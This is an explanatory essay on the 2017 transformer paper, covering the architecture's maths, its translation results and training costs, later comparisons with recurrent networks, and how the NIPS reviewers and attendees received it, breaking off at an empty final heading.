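# How the 2017 transformer paper was received inside and outside Google

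## Machine translation in 2017 and what the transformer changed

The transformer is a design for neural networks that process sequences, such as the words of a sentence. Nearly all large language models use it, including the ones behind current chatbots and coding agents. *Attention Is All You Need*, posted online in June 2017, introduced it as a faster and more accurate way to translate text. The paper's eight authors all did the work at Google: Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer, Niki Parmar, Jakob Uszkoreit, Llion Jones, Aidan Gomez, Łukasz Kaiser and Illia Polosukhin. They presented the paper later in 2017 at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in Long Beach, California.

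### Encoders, decoders and the LSTM

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers inside it are its parameters. Training adjusts them slightly, over many examples, to bring the output closer to the right answer.

In 2016 most neural translation systems followed a design that Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) had shown to work at scale in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. The design uses two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. The first, the encoder, reads the source sentence and updates its state, a list of numbers, at each word. After the last word, the state has to represent the whole sentence. The second network, the decoder, starts from that state and writes the translation word by word, each time computing a probability for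 every word in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the words already written. Sutskever and colleagues noted the decoder's similarity to a language model, a model that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Without the source sentence, the decoder would be one. Their network had 384 million parameters, represented each sentence with 8,000 numbers, and took about ten days to train on a machine with eight GPUs (graphics chips that do many calculations at once).

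Both halves used a particular recurrent network called long short-term memory, or LSTM. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed it against a known weakness of recurrent networks: the error signal that drives learning decays as it travels back through many steps. The LSTM keeps a separate memory and controls access to it with gates. In the experiments of *Long Short-Term Memory*, it learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. In the notation of Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, the update at step $t$, with input word $x_t$ and previous state $h_{t-1}$, is:

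$$f_t,\; i_t,\; o_t = \sigma(\text{Linear}([x_t, h_{t-1}])) \quad \text{(three gates, each with its own weights)}$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(\text{Linear}([x_t, h_{t-1}]))$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. So the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory $c_{t-1}$ remains, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new material enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result the rest of the network can use.

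Every gate depends on $h_{t-1}$, the state after the previous word. Computing the gates for word 30 therefore requires the state after word 29, which requires the state after word 28, and so on back to the start. Extra processors can handle other sentences at the same time, but they cannot reduce the number of steps that must run in order within one sentence.

### What attention added in 2014

Translation researchers first worried about a different problem, the fixed-size state between encoder and decoder. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that it was a bottleneck, since a sentence of 50 words had to fit in the same space as a sentence of five. Their remedy was to keep the encoder's state at every source word and let the decoder draw on all of them. Before writing word $i$, the decoder scores each source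 position $j$, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j .$$

This operation, called attention, builds each output as a weighted average of other positions' values, with weights computed from the data. A small network scores the positions and is trained together with the rest of the model, without labels showing which English word matches which French one. In one test sentence, the weights skipped two English words to match "Area" with "zone", then moved back through the skipped words, because French puts the adjectives after the noun.

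Researchers measured such gains in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. On English to French, attention raised the score of Bahdanau and colleagues' network from 17.82 to 26.75. The network without attention got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the one with attention showed no decline even at 50 words or more. The distance inside the network between source words and their translations mattered. Sutskever and colleagues, whose network had no attention, had found that reversing the source sentence raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6, apparently because this put the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation.

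BLEU is only a rough measure of translation quality, though. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) tuned their system directly towards a BLEU-like score, which raised its BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, who graded 500 translations from 0 to 6, gave the two versions average scores of 4.46 and 4.44.

That system, built for Google's translation service, shows where the field stood a year before the transformer. Its encoder and decoder each had eight LSTM layers, 1,024 units wide, and were connected by attention. It broke text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("feud" became "fe" and "ud"), so that it could handle rare words. Training it on English and French took 96 GPUs about six days.

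Much of the design of Google's 2016 translation system was meant to reduce the delay caused by processing words one at a time. Wu and colleagues put each layer on its own GPU, so that the second layer could start on the first word while the first layer moved on to the second word. This works only if the layers read in one direction. Reading both ways gives each word context from both sides, but Wu and colleagues allowed it only in the bottom encoder layer, because two-way layers throughout would have left just two GPUs working in parallel. They also computed attention using the decoder's bottom layer, because using the top layer would have removed all parallelism from the decoder. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the engineers on that paper, later co-wrote the transformer paper.

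### The transformer, step by step

By 2017, attention was a standard addition to recurrent networks. Self-attention, in which the positions of one sequence draw on each other, was also already in use, and Vaswani and colleagues cite earlier examples in reading comprehension and summarization. They kept the encoder and decoder but removed the recurrence. According to the paper's note on contributions, Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first working models, and Shazeer proposed the form of attention described below.

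*Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's public announcement of the design, explained the idea with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to process the words between "bank" and "river" one at a time before it can tell which kind of bank is meant, while a transformer compares "bank" with every other word directly.

Each token enters as a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, with $d = 512$ in the basic model. The network multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Intuitively, the query describes what information is relevant to the token, the key describes what the token can be matched on, and the value holds the information passed on when a query and key match, though training sets the matrices and doesn't guarantee these meanings. The network multiplies the query of "bank"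 with the key of each token, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the scores were 3 for "river", 1 for "crossing", 0 for "the", and far lower for everything else, the weights for those three words would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the new vector for "bank" would consist mostly of the value of "river".

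With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For a sentence of 50 tokens, $QK^T$ is a 50-by-50 table that holds the score of every token against every other. No entry depends on another, so a GPU can compute them all at once. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps them in a workable range. If the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With $d_k = 64$, the divisor is 8. Without it, typical scores would be around 8 in size, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, and the network would get almost no signal about how to improve.

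A single weighted average blurs together different relations between words. The transformer therefore runs eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel, so that each can pick up a different relation. Each head has its own matrices and uses vectors of 64 numbers instead of 512. The transformer joins the eight results and mixes them with one more matrix. In total, this takes about as much computation as one full-width head.

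Something is still missing, because a weighted average takes no account of order. With nothing else added, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give each word the same result. Vaswani and colleagues add to each token's vector a pattern of numbers that encodes its position:

$$PE_{(pos,2i)} = \sin(pos/10000^{2i/d}), \qquad PE_{(pos,2i+1)} = \cos(pos/10000^{2i/d})$$

The entries in the position vectors follow waves of different lengths, from about 6 positions to about 63,000. The researchers chose waves because the vector a fixed distance from any position is a linear function of the vector at that position, which they hoped would make relative distance easy to learn. Position vectors that the network learned worked about equally well.

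After attention, every token passes separately through a small feed-forward network of two matrix multiplications. Attention and the feed-forward network together make one layer, and the encoder stacks six of them. The decoder also has six layers, each with an extra attention step that is essentially the attention introduced in 2014. In that step, the queries come from the translation so far, and the keys and values come from the encoder.

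During training, the correct translation is available in full, and a decoder that could look ahead would copy the next word. The transformer prevents this with a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight becomes zero. The decoder can then be trained on all the words of a translation at once, predicting each from the words before it. When it translates a new sentence, it still writes one token at a time, so the decoder gains parallelism only in training.

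### Counting the operations

Vaswani and colleagues justified the design with a comparison of costs per layer. Self-attention compares every pair of the $n$ tokens, at a cost of about $d$ multiplications for each pair, which makes $n^2d$. A recurrent layer multiplies a vector of length $d$ by a $d$-by-$d$ matrix for each token, which makes $nd^2$. The first cost divided by the second is simply $n/d$. For $d = 512$:

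| Tokens (n) | Self-attention, n²d | Recurrence, nd² | Steps in sequence, self-attention | Steps in sequence, recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | 13 million | 1 | 50 |
| 512 | 134 million | 134 million | 1 | 512 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 billion | 524 million | 1 | 2,000 |

At the length of an ordinary sentence, self-attention needs a tenth of the arithmetic that recurrence does. The two need the same amount when $n$ equals $d$, and recurrence needs less when $n$ is larger. Vaswani and colleagues pointed this out, and noted that sentences in translation are usually shorter than 512 tokens. For very long inputs, they suggested limiting attention to nearby positions. Self-attention keeps two other advantages over recurrence at any length. Its number of sequential steps stays constant, and a signal travels between two distant words in one step, compared with up to $n$ steps in recurrence.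 Convolutional networks, the other rival in 2017, also process all positions in parallel, but the path between two words grows with their distance.

The first two columns of numbers understate the transformer's arithmetic, because $n^2d$ covers only the mixing of positions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, also counted the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, the matrix that merges the heads, and the feed-forward network. Together these hold $12d^2$ parameters per layer, and each token uses all of them. For 50 tokens they require 157 million multiplications, more than a hundred times the 1.3 million for the mixing. An LSTM layer of the same width has eight $d$-by-$d$ matrices, which require 105 million. So at equal width a complete transformer layer does more arithmetic than an LSTM layer, but it saves time because it doesn't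 have to wait for the previous word to be processed. The reversal is also smaller in the fuller count, since the quadratic part only catches up with the rest of the layer at about $12d$, or some 6,000 tokens. Beyond that it keeps growing without limit, which is one reason Feng and colleagues and others have gone back to recurrent designs.

Vaswani and colleagues called sequential computation a "fundamental constraint" of recurrent models. Researchers have since found a way round it, though years too late to help anyone choosing a design in 2017. In *ParaRNN* (2025), Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues treat the steps of a recurrent network as one large system of equations, guess all the states at once, and correct the guesses together. Three rounds of correction were enough. With a simplified LSTM they reached speeds up to 665 times those of step-by-step processing, and they trained models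 of 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. The solver doesn't fix the LSTM's other weaknesses, however, because it reproduces the original network's behaviour exactly, according to *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026).

### Why parallel training might matter

Faster training matters much more if a model keeps improving with size and data than if it soon stops improving. Compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Vaswani and colleagues estimated it by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and the speed of each. For Google's 2016 system, 96 GPUs each running at 2.8 trillion operations per second for six days give about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

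Data was the other limit. A translation system learns from pairs of matching sentences, which are scarce compared with ordinary text. Pretraining avoids the shortage by first training a model on a large amount of unlabelled text, then adapting it to a particular task. Bahdanau and colleagues had already raised the idea in 2014, noting that one could pretrain an encoder on a much larger corpus in a single language, but they did not try it.

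A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. The version that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to transformer language models in 2020 has the form

$$L(C) = (C_c/C)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.05,$$

where $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the next token, $C$ is compute and $C_c$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls. At 0.05, ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 percent. This sounds meagre, but the trend held across eight orders of magnitude. Such a curve is a description of measurements, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, warns that different experimental conditions can give different slopes.

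None of this was established in June 2017. Six months later, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported smooth curves of this kind for language models as their training data grew. The models were LSTMs and another recurrent design, and their exponents were almost identical. A reader could fairly have taken this to suggest that more data brings steady progress and that architecture has little effect on its pace.

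The paper's later importance is not in dispute. It is much less clear whether people at the time missed that importance or saw it and did not act, and whether anyone could have known. The last question also matters for research policy, because a rule that restricted research according to how much it raises what AI systems can later do would depend on reviewers who judge a paper using only what is known at the time. In June 2017, such a reviewer would have been looking at a paper about translating English into German and French.

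## What the experiments of 2017 and 2018 showed

### Translation scores and training cost

The paper's two translation tests used data from WMT 2014, a yearly competition whose data sets had become standard benchmarks. The English–German set had about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and the English–French set had 36 million. Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. The base model had 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps, which took 12 hours. The big model had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps, which took three and a half days.

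"Attention Is All You Need" compared the transformer's scores with published scores for competing systems, without retraining those systems. Google's 2016 system and Baidu's Deep-Att were recurrent, while ByteNet and ConvS2S were convolutional. The "mixture of experts" was a recurrent network with a large bank of small feed-forward networks, only a few of which ran for any given token. Some of the published scores came from ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. Using an ensemble usually raises the score and always multiplies the computation required.

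| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | German training FLOP | French training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | 23.75 | – | – | – |
| Deep-Att | – | 39.2 | – | $1.0 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Google 2016 | 24.6 | 39.92 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | $9.6 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
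| Deep-Att, ensemble | – | 40.4 | – | $8.0 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Google 2016, ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.0 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

On German, the base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles, after half a day of training. On French, the base model came last among the systems with a score, while the big model beat all the single models but scored below the two best ensembles.

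Dividing each rival's training compute by the transformer's gives the following ratios:

| Rival | German, against base | German, against big | French, against big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Att | – | – | 4.3 |
| Google 2016 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| ConvS2S | 2.9 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Mixture of experts | 6.1 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Google 2016, ensemble | 55 | 7.8 | 48 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 23 | 3.3 | 52 |

The abstract says the French result took "a small fraction" of the compute used by the best earlier models, and the ratios support this. On German, the base model used little compute, but the big model used as much as Google's 2016 system and more than twice as much as ConvS2S.

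The FLOP figures are rough because they are calculated from training time and an assumed speed for each type of GPU. A GPU that is waiting for data counts as if it were calculating, so a design that keeps its GPUs busy appears to use less compute even when it does the same arithmetic. That difference matters to whoever pays for the GPUs, but it is weak evidence of how much a network learns from each operation. The table also can't give the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an old method needs more compute than a new one to reach the same performance, because no earlier system reached 27.3 on German and Vaswani and colleagues did not try to improve one until it did.

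### The figures the reviewers probably saw

The scores differ between versions of the paper. The abstract on the conference's proceedings site lists a model with 165 million parameters that scored 27.5 on German, "over 1 BLEU" better than the best ensemble, and 41.1 on French. The full paper on the same site gives 213 million parameters, 28.4 on German, a gain of more than 2 BLEU, and 41.0 on French. In the version now online, Vaswani and colleagues give 41.8 for French in the abstract and the results table, but a sentence in the results section still has 41.0. The discrepancy matters because only the higher score beats every ensemble on French.

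The most likely explanation for the odd abstract is that the authors entered it when they submitted the paper and nobody updated it after they trained a larger model. This is an inference from the mismatch, and no document confirms it. If it is right, the reviewers saw scores of 27.5 and 41.1, which put the lead over the best German ensemble at about 1.1 BLEU, roughly half of what later readers saw. That abstract also includes the phrase "significantly less time to train" but gives no hours or GPU count.

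The reviewers probably also did not see the only experiment outside translation. The version now online includes a test on constituency parsing, the task of dividing a sentence into nested phrases, but the proceedings text does not. A four-layer transformer trained on about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* scored 91.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. An earlier recurrent encoder-decoder had scored 88.3 with the same data, and the best specialised parser, the Recurrent Neural Network Grammar, had scored 93.3. With about 17 million extra sentences labelled by other parsers, the transformer scored 92.7. These results were good evidence that the design could do more than translate, though parsing also turns a sentence into another sequence. In the proceedings text, the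 authors say only that they plan to try other tasks, including ones with images, audio and video.

### Ablations and gaps

An ablation measures how much one part of a model contributes by changing or removing it. Vaswani and colleagues ran their ablations on translation into German, using a separate set of sentences on which the base model scored 25.8 BLEU. With one attention head instead of eight, the score fell to 24.9, and with 32 heads to 25.4. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep it from simply memorising the examples, lowered the score by 1.2. A model with two layers instead of six scored 23.7. Doubling the width of the token vectors raised the score to 26.0, and the big model reached 26.4. They concluded that "bigger models are better", although a version with eight layers did slightly worse than the one with six.

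None of the paper's ablations replaced self-attention with an LSTM and kept the rest of the model the same. This is a serious gap, because the transformer differed from recurrent models in many other ways. It used several attention heads and applied attention to the source sentence in every decoder layer. It also used layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training stable, and label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than certain of the right word. Any of these might work equally well in a recurrent network, so the paper's results can't show how much of the gain came from self-attention.

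The experiments also left out what later made the design important. None of them trained a language model on large amounts of ordinary text or used pretraining. The ablations varied the transformer's size but not a rival's, so they could not show whether its lead grows or shrinks as models get larger. Even the big transformer was smaller than the 384-million-parameter recurrent network that Sutskever and colleagues had trained in 2014. The big transformer processed about 7.5 billion tokens of German in training, but a German data set the same size as its training set holds roughly 130 million tokens, by the count in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. It must therefore have processed each sentence more than 50 times, so its results reveal little about how it would respond to a hundred times as much new text.

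### Recurrent networks with the transformer's techniques

Ten months after the transformer paper appeared, a Google group that included two of its eight authors, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, supplied part of the missing comparison. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) gave Google's recurrent system several attention heads, layer normalization, label smoothing and synchronous training, in which all GPUs update the model in step. They also let all six encoder layers read in both directions, which the designers of the 2016 system had avoided for speed. They called the new network RNMT+ and compared it with the big transformer on the same WMT 2014 tasks.

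| | Transformer, big | RNMT+ |
|---|---|---|
| French BLEU | 40.73 | 41.00 |
| German BLEU | 27.94 | 28.49 |
| Parameters | 375 million | 379 million |
| FLOP per sentence pair, one forward pass | 31.2 billion | 28.1 billion |
| GPUs | 16 | 32 |
| Training time, French | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Training time, German | 48 hours | 40 hours |
| Sentence pairs per second on each GPU | 50 | 30 |

The recurrent network scored slightly higher on both languages. The lead is weak evidence that it was better, because Chen and colleagues measured how much scores varied within a training run but not between repeated runs. They also found that cleaning up the output text in the usual ways adds about 0.6 BLEU, which is more than the difference between the two networks. But even a tie was notable, because Google's recurrent system had trailed the big transformer by 3.8 BLEU on German in the 2017 table.

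The lower rows of the table show the transformer's remaining advantage. RNMT+ needed twice as many GPU-hours on French (3,840 against 1,920) and 1.7 times as many on German. It did 10 percent less arithmetic per sentence pair, but each GPU processed 40 percent fewer pairs per second. A GPU running the transformer therefore did nearly twice as much arithmetic per second as one running the recurrent network. From these figures, a reader in the spring of 2018 could estimate that parallelism saved about half the hardware time at equal translation quality. That saving was useful but hardly looked revolutionary, and it was much smaller than the ratios of four to seven that the 2017 paper implied for single recurrent models.

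Removing the techniques one at a time confirmed that they helped both designs. Without label smoothing, RNMT+ lost 0.7 BLEU on French and the transformer lost 0.2. With only a single attention head, they lost 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. Neither model would train without layer normalization.

Chen and colleagues also built hybrids. A transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 on French, better than either pure design, while a recurrent encoder with a transformer decoder scored 39.92. They concluded that the transformer was better at extracting meaning from the source, and the recurrent network was better at "conditional language modeling", or writing the output word by word. Anyone building a language model, which is essentially a decoder without a source sentence, would therefore have had a reason to prefer recurrence.

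In July, a study from Amazon, *How Much Attention Do You Need?* (Domhan, 2018), cast doubt on that inference. Domhan built translation models from interchangeable parts and trained each version three times. On newer English–German data, a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 27.4 and a complete transformer scored 27.6, so the recurrent decoder brought no benefit. More surprisingly, a decoder with neither recurrence nor self-attention still scored 25.3, although its only inputs apart from the source sentence were the previous word and its position. If a decoder can translate passably with almost no access to its earlier output, then translation is a poor test of how well a decoder models language.

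The main experiment in Domhan's study turned a recurrent network into a transformer one step at a time. The plain recurrent network scored 23.8 BLEU on the English–German data. Multiple heads brought it to 24.4, attention to the source after every decoder layer to 25.5, and the feed-forward networks to 26.7. The two position and normalization changes in between lowered the score slightly. The model then differed from a transformer only in using LSTMs instead of self-attention, and about three quarters of the original gap to the transformer had closed. The remaining 0.9 BLEU is the best estimate from those years of what self-attention contributed to translation quality.

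On a small data set of 200,000 sentence pairs, the remaining gap was only 0.3. This could suggest that self-attention helps more when there is more data, but the evidence is weak because the models for the small data set were also twice as wide.

### Long sentences and nested structure

Vaswani and colleagues expected the short path between distant words to improve quality as well as speed, by making it easier to learn how those words relate. Two groups tested this in 2018 using grammar tasks.

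Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, used sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". To choose "are" over "is", a model has to connect the verb with "keys" and ignore the nearer noun, "cabinet". They trained LSTMs and transformers as small language models, with two to four layers and at most 512 units per layer, and searched for the best settings for each. The LSTMs chose the right verb more often, and their lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of misleading nouns in between. They were also slightly better at predicting text in general, with a perplexity of 67.1 against 69.1. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words among which a model is still undecided, so lower is better.)

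In the other task, the networks had to work out how two formulas were logically related. The formulas were written in an artificial language of six symbols combined with "and", "or" and "not". LSTMs and transformers did equally well when trained on formulas of all lengths, but LSTMs handled longer formulas better when the training formulas had no more than six operators. Tran and colleagues concluded that recurrence "should not be sacrificed for efficiency" where nested structure matters, though they acknowledged that transformers did as well or better at translation.

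In August, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Why Self-Attention?*, ran a similar test on full-sized translation models. They gave each model an English sentence with two German translations that differed only in whether the verb was singular or plural, and counted how often it assigned the correct one the higher probability. Where subject and verb were more than ten words apart, the transformer was right 97.1 percent of the time, the better of two recurrent networks 96.3 percent and the convolutional network 84.9 percent. The transformer's small lead came from distances of 11 and 12 words. From 13 words on, the recurrent network did equally well or better. When Tang and colleagues later retrained the models with matched techniques, using Domhan's configurations, the recurrent network scored 96.9 percent and the transformer 96.6 percent.

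These results count against the path-length argument, at least within a sentence. The convolutional network also had shorter paths than the recurrent ones, yet it clearly performed worst. Tang and colleagues also offered an explanation for the transformer's earlier loss to the recurrent network. When they copied the small models and small data of Tran and colleagues, a transformer with two heads scored 71.9 percent against the recurrent network's 77.7. With eight heads it reached 75.3. Much of the transformer's apparent weakness at grammar therefore came from having too few heads.

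The transformer's clear win was in translating ambiguous words, such as the German *Schlange*, which can mean a snake or a line of people. In German-to-English translation, the transformer preferred the right sense 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.0 percent for the recurrent network. When both models used matched techniques, that lead also shrank, to 89.1 percent against 88.1 percent.

A reader in late 2018 could reasonably conclude that the official explanation for the transformer's quality was wrong or incomplete, but the experiments did not justify a broader conclusion. The tests contained nothing longer than a sentence. Thirteen words between a subject and its verb, though long for a sentence, is a short distance for a model that processes whole documents. The models of Tran and colleagues were also tiny, and results from small models are unreliable evidence about large ones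 unless something is known about how the difference between designs changes with scale.

### Scaling curves without a transformer

One large study had addressed exactly that question in December 2017, at the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers behind *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* spent about 50 years of GPU time training models on larger and larger portions of the same data. In every field they tried, error fell along a curve of the form

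$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{-\beta},$$

where $m$ is the amount of training data, $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the model, and $\beta$ is the exponent. For two architectures A and B, the ratio of their errors is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_A(m)}{\varepsilon_B(m)} = \frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_B}\, m^{\beta_B - \beta_A}.$$

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the better architecture keeps the same relative lead at every scale. If they differ, the lead grows with scale, and a design that looks slightly better today may be far better with a thousand times the data.

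Whenever the Baidu group compared architectures within a field, the exponents were the same. They were about 0.066 for the recurrent language models that predicted whole words, and 0.30 for two quite different speech recognisers. Better architectures lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. The group reported that it had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent".

Even on this view, architecture matters more than it may seem. With an exponent of 0.066, ten times the data lowers a language model's error by only 14 percent. A design that cuts error by 5 percent therefore helps as much as 2.2 times the data, and one that cuts it by 10 percent helps as much as five times the data. But this multiple would stay the same as the data grow, so one could measure it once and rely on it. The Baidu group therefore advised trying out architectures on small data sets and expecting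 the relative gains to hold on larger ones.

The study did not include a transformer, so it was an open question whether this applied to one. Translation was the only field where the transformer had a record, and there the study tested only an LSTM network with attention, so it did not compare architectures. A careful reader could take equal exponents as a sensible default, but the study did not establish them for the transformer.

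Following the advice on small data could also have misled people. In one of their checks, Tang and colleagues trained a recurrent network and a transformer on about 135,000 sentence pairs, and the two practically tied, with 7.3 and 7.2 BLEU. With the same settings and 5.9 million pairs, they scored 23.3 and 26.7. Anyone choosing an architecture from the small test would have seen no reason to switch to the transformer. These four scores don't establish that transformers make better use of data. Scores around 7 mean that neither model could really translate, and once the recurrent network had the transformer's techniques, the gap on the full data shrank from 3.4 BLEU to 0.5. Tang and colleagues did not repeat the small test with the matched models, so their results don't show whether the transformer's advantage with more data came from its architecture or from the training techniques.

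## What reviewers and readers wrote at the time

The NIPS reviewers were the first people required to judge the paper formally in writing. The conference publishes its reviews of accepted papers, so anyone can read what the reviewers thought before the transformer was famous.

### The three reviews

Three anonymous reviewers judged the submission from Vaswani and colleagues. Reviewer 1 was the most enthusiastic, calling the paper "a clear accept" and "already the talk of the community". Reviewer 1 argued that a major improvement to the encoder-decoder design would affect the field almost at once because so many language systems used it. None of the underlying techniques seemed "strikingly novel" to this reviewer, who credited the paper with combining them and finding the details that made the combination work as well as LSTMs. Domhan's experiments a year later support that view, since most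 of the transformer's lead came from parts that also helped a recurrent network.

Reviewer 1 had also spent a lot of time rebuilding the model and listed the difficulties. Many of the settings appeared only in the released code. The learning rate schedule, which sets how large each adjustment in training is, mattered a great deal. The simplest training method, which works for LSTMs, seemed to fail.

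Reviewer 1 already knew of the paper. Vaswani and colleagues had put it online on 12 June, and according to Reviewer 1 many people were already trying to replicate the results. In NIPS's *opening remarks* (2017), the organisers reported that such exposure went with higher acceptance rates: 15 percent for papers that were not online, 25 percent for those that were online but that reviewers had not seen, and 35 percent for those that reviewers had seen. They added that many hypotheses fit these numbers. An obvious one is that people post their better papers. Reviewer 1's praise is therefore good evidence that the paper had a reputation by the summer, but it isn't fully independent of that reputation.

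Reviewer 1 credited the transformer with significantly improving the parsing scores of encoder-decoder networks, although the proceedings text has no parsing experiment. Either the submitted draft had one, or Reviewer 1 found the results elsewhere, perhaps with the code. So at least one reviewer knew of results on a task other than translation.

Reviewer 2 credited "Attention Is All You Need" with shorter training and a lead of "about 1 BLEU point" over earlier work. The BLEU figure matches the paper's older abstract, which makes it more likely that the reviewers saw that version's scores.

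Reviewer 2 also found the most to criticise. The draft lacked a mathematical definition of multi-head attention, and one diagram left it unclear whether keys and values were the same vectors. The ablations had no significance tests, so readers could not tell whether a difference of a few tenths of a BLEU point was more than chance. The reviewer's most probing request was for a test, on long sentences, of the claim that short paths between distant words help a network to connect them. Two groups ran such tests in 2018, using grammar tasks, and found little of the expected advantage.

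Reviewer 3 wrote only seven sentences, and described the work as "an approach for machine translation using attention based layers". The reviewer found the paper easy to follow, liked practical hints such as the scaling of the attention scores, and hoped for a more in-depth version. Reviewer 3 also thought the paper gave enough detail for others to replicate the work, but Reviewer 1 had tried to do so and had needed the code.

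Niki Parmar, a co-author, later remembered one positive review, one extremely positive one, and one that amounted to "This is OK". The published reviews fit her account. Reviewer 1 clearly wrote the extremely positive one, and Reviewer 3 probably wrote the lukewarm one, though Reviewer 2 raised more objections.

None of the three reviewers wrote about general language ability, the possible effects of making the network much larger, or risk. Reviewer 1 came closest to discussing size, noting that the design removes "a serial training bottleneck", but concluded only that training would be more efficient. The reviewers' silence about risk is weak evidence of what they believed, because conferences mainly ask reviewers whether a paper is sound, clear and new, and a system for translating sentences into German gave no obvious cause for alarm. Apart from Reviewer 1's forecast for language processing,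 the published reviews don't assess the paper's effect on AI capabilities.

### Poster 124

NIPS received 3,240 submissions and accepted 679. The organisers gave 40 of these a full talk and 112 a short one. The other 527, most of the accepted papers, had only a poster. The transformer paper was in the poster session on Wednesday 6 December, from 7:00 to 10:30 in the evening. The printed programme listed it as number 124 of 226 (NIPS, 2017).

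The transformer paper had plenty of competition at NIPS 2017. Synced (2017) counted 8,000 attendees, the most in the conference's history. Reporting for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, camel (2017), in *NIPS 2017今天开启议程*, counted 45 accepted papers from Google alone. Most of the 25 posters that NIPS listed just before the transformer concerned generative adversarial networks or close relatives, in which one network produces artificial data, typically images, and another tries to tell it from real data. Judging by the number of posters, this was a much busier topic than attention.

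The programme chairs chose three best papers, none of them about language. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm won for a method of playing games with hidden information, such as poker. Wittawat Jitkrittum and colleagues won for a fast statistical test of whether a model fits a set of data. Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi won for a training method that accounts for how much a model's errors vary, and their poster hung at number 212 in the same session as the transformer's. The conference's test-of-time award went to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht for a 2007 paper on speeding up kernel machines, an older family of learning methods. Only three of the 679 papers won a best-paper prize, so the transformer paper's lack of one is only slight evidence that the chairs undervalued it.

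The authors remember the evening more warmly. They recall talking until they were hoarse, and Uszkoreit remembers that there was still a crowd at half past ten, when security told them to leave. Sepp Hochreiter, one of the two inventors of the LSTM, had co-written a paper shown nearby, at number 134, and came over to praise the work. People told these stories years later, when the paper was famous, so they may have been embellished. Still, if Reviewer 1 was right about the talk in the community, a crowd at the poster would be expected.

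### How Google and the authors described the work

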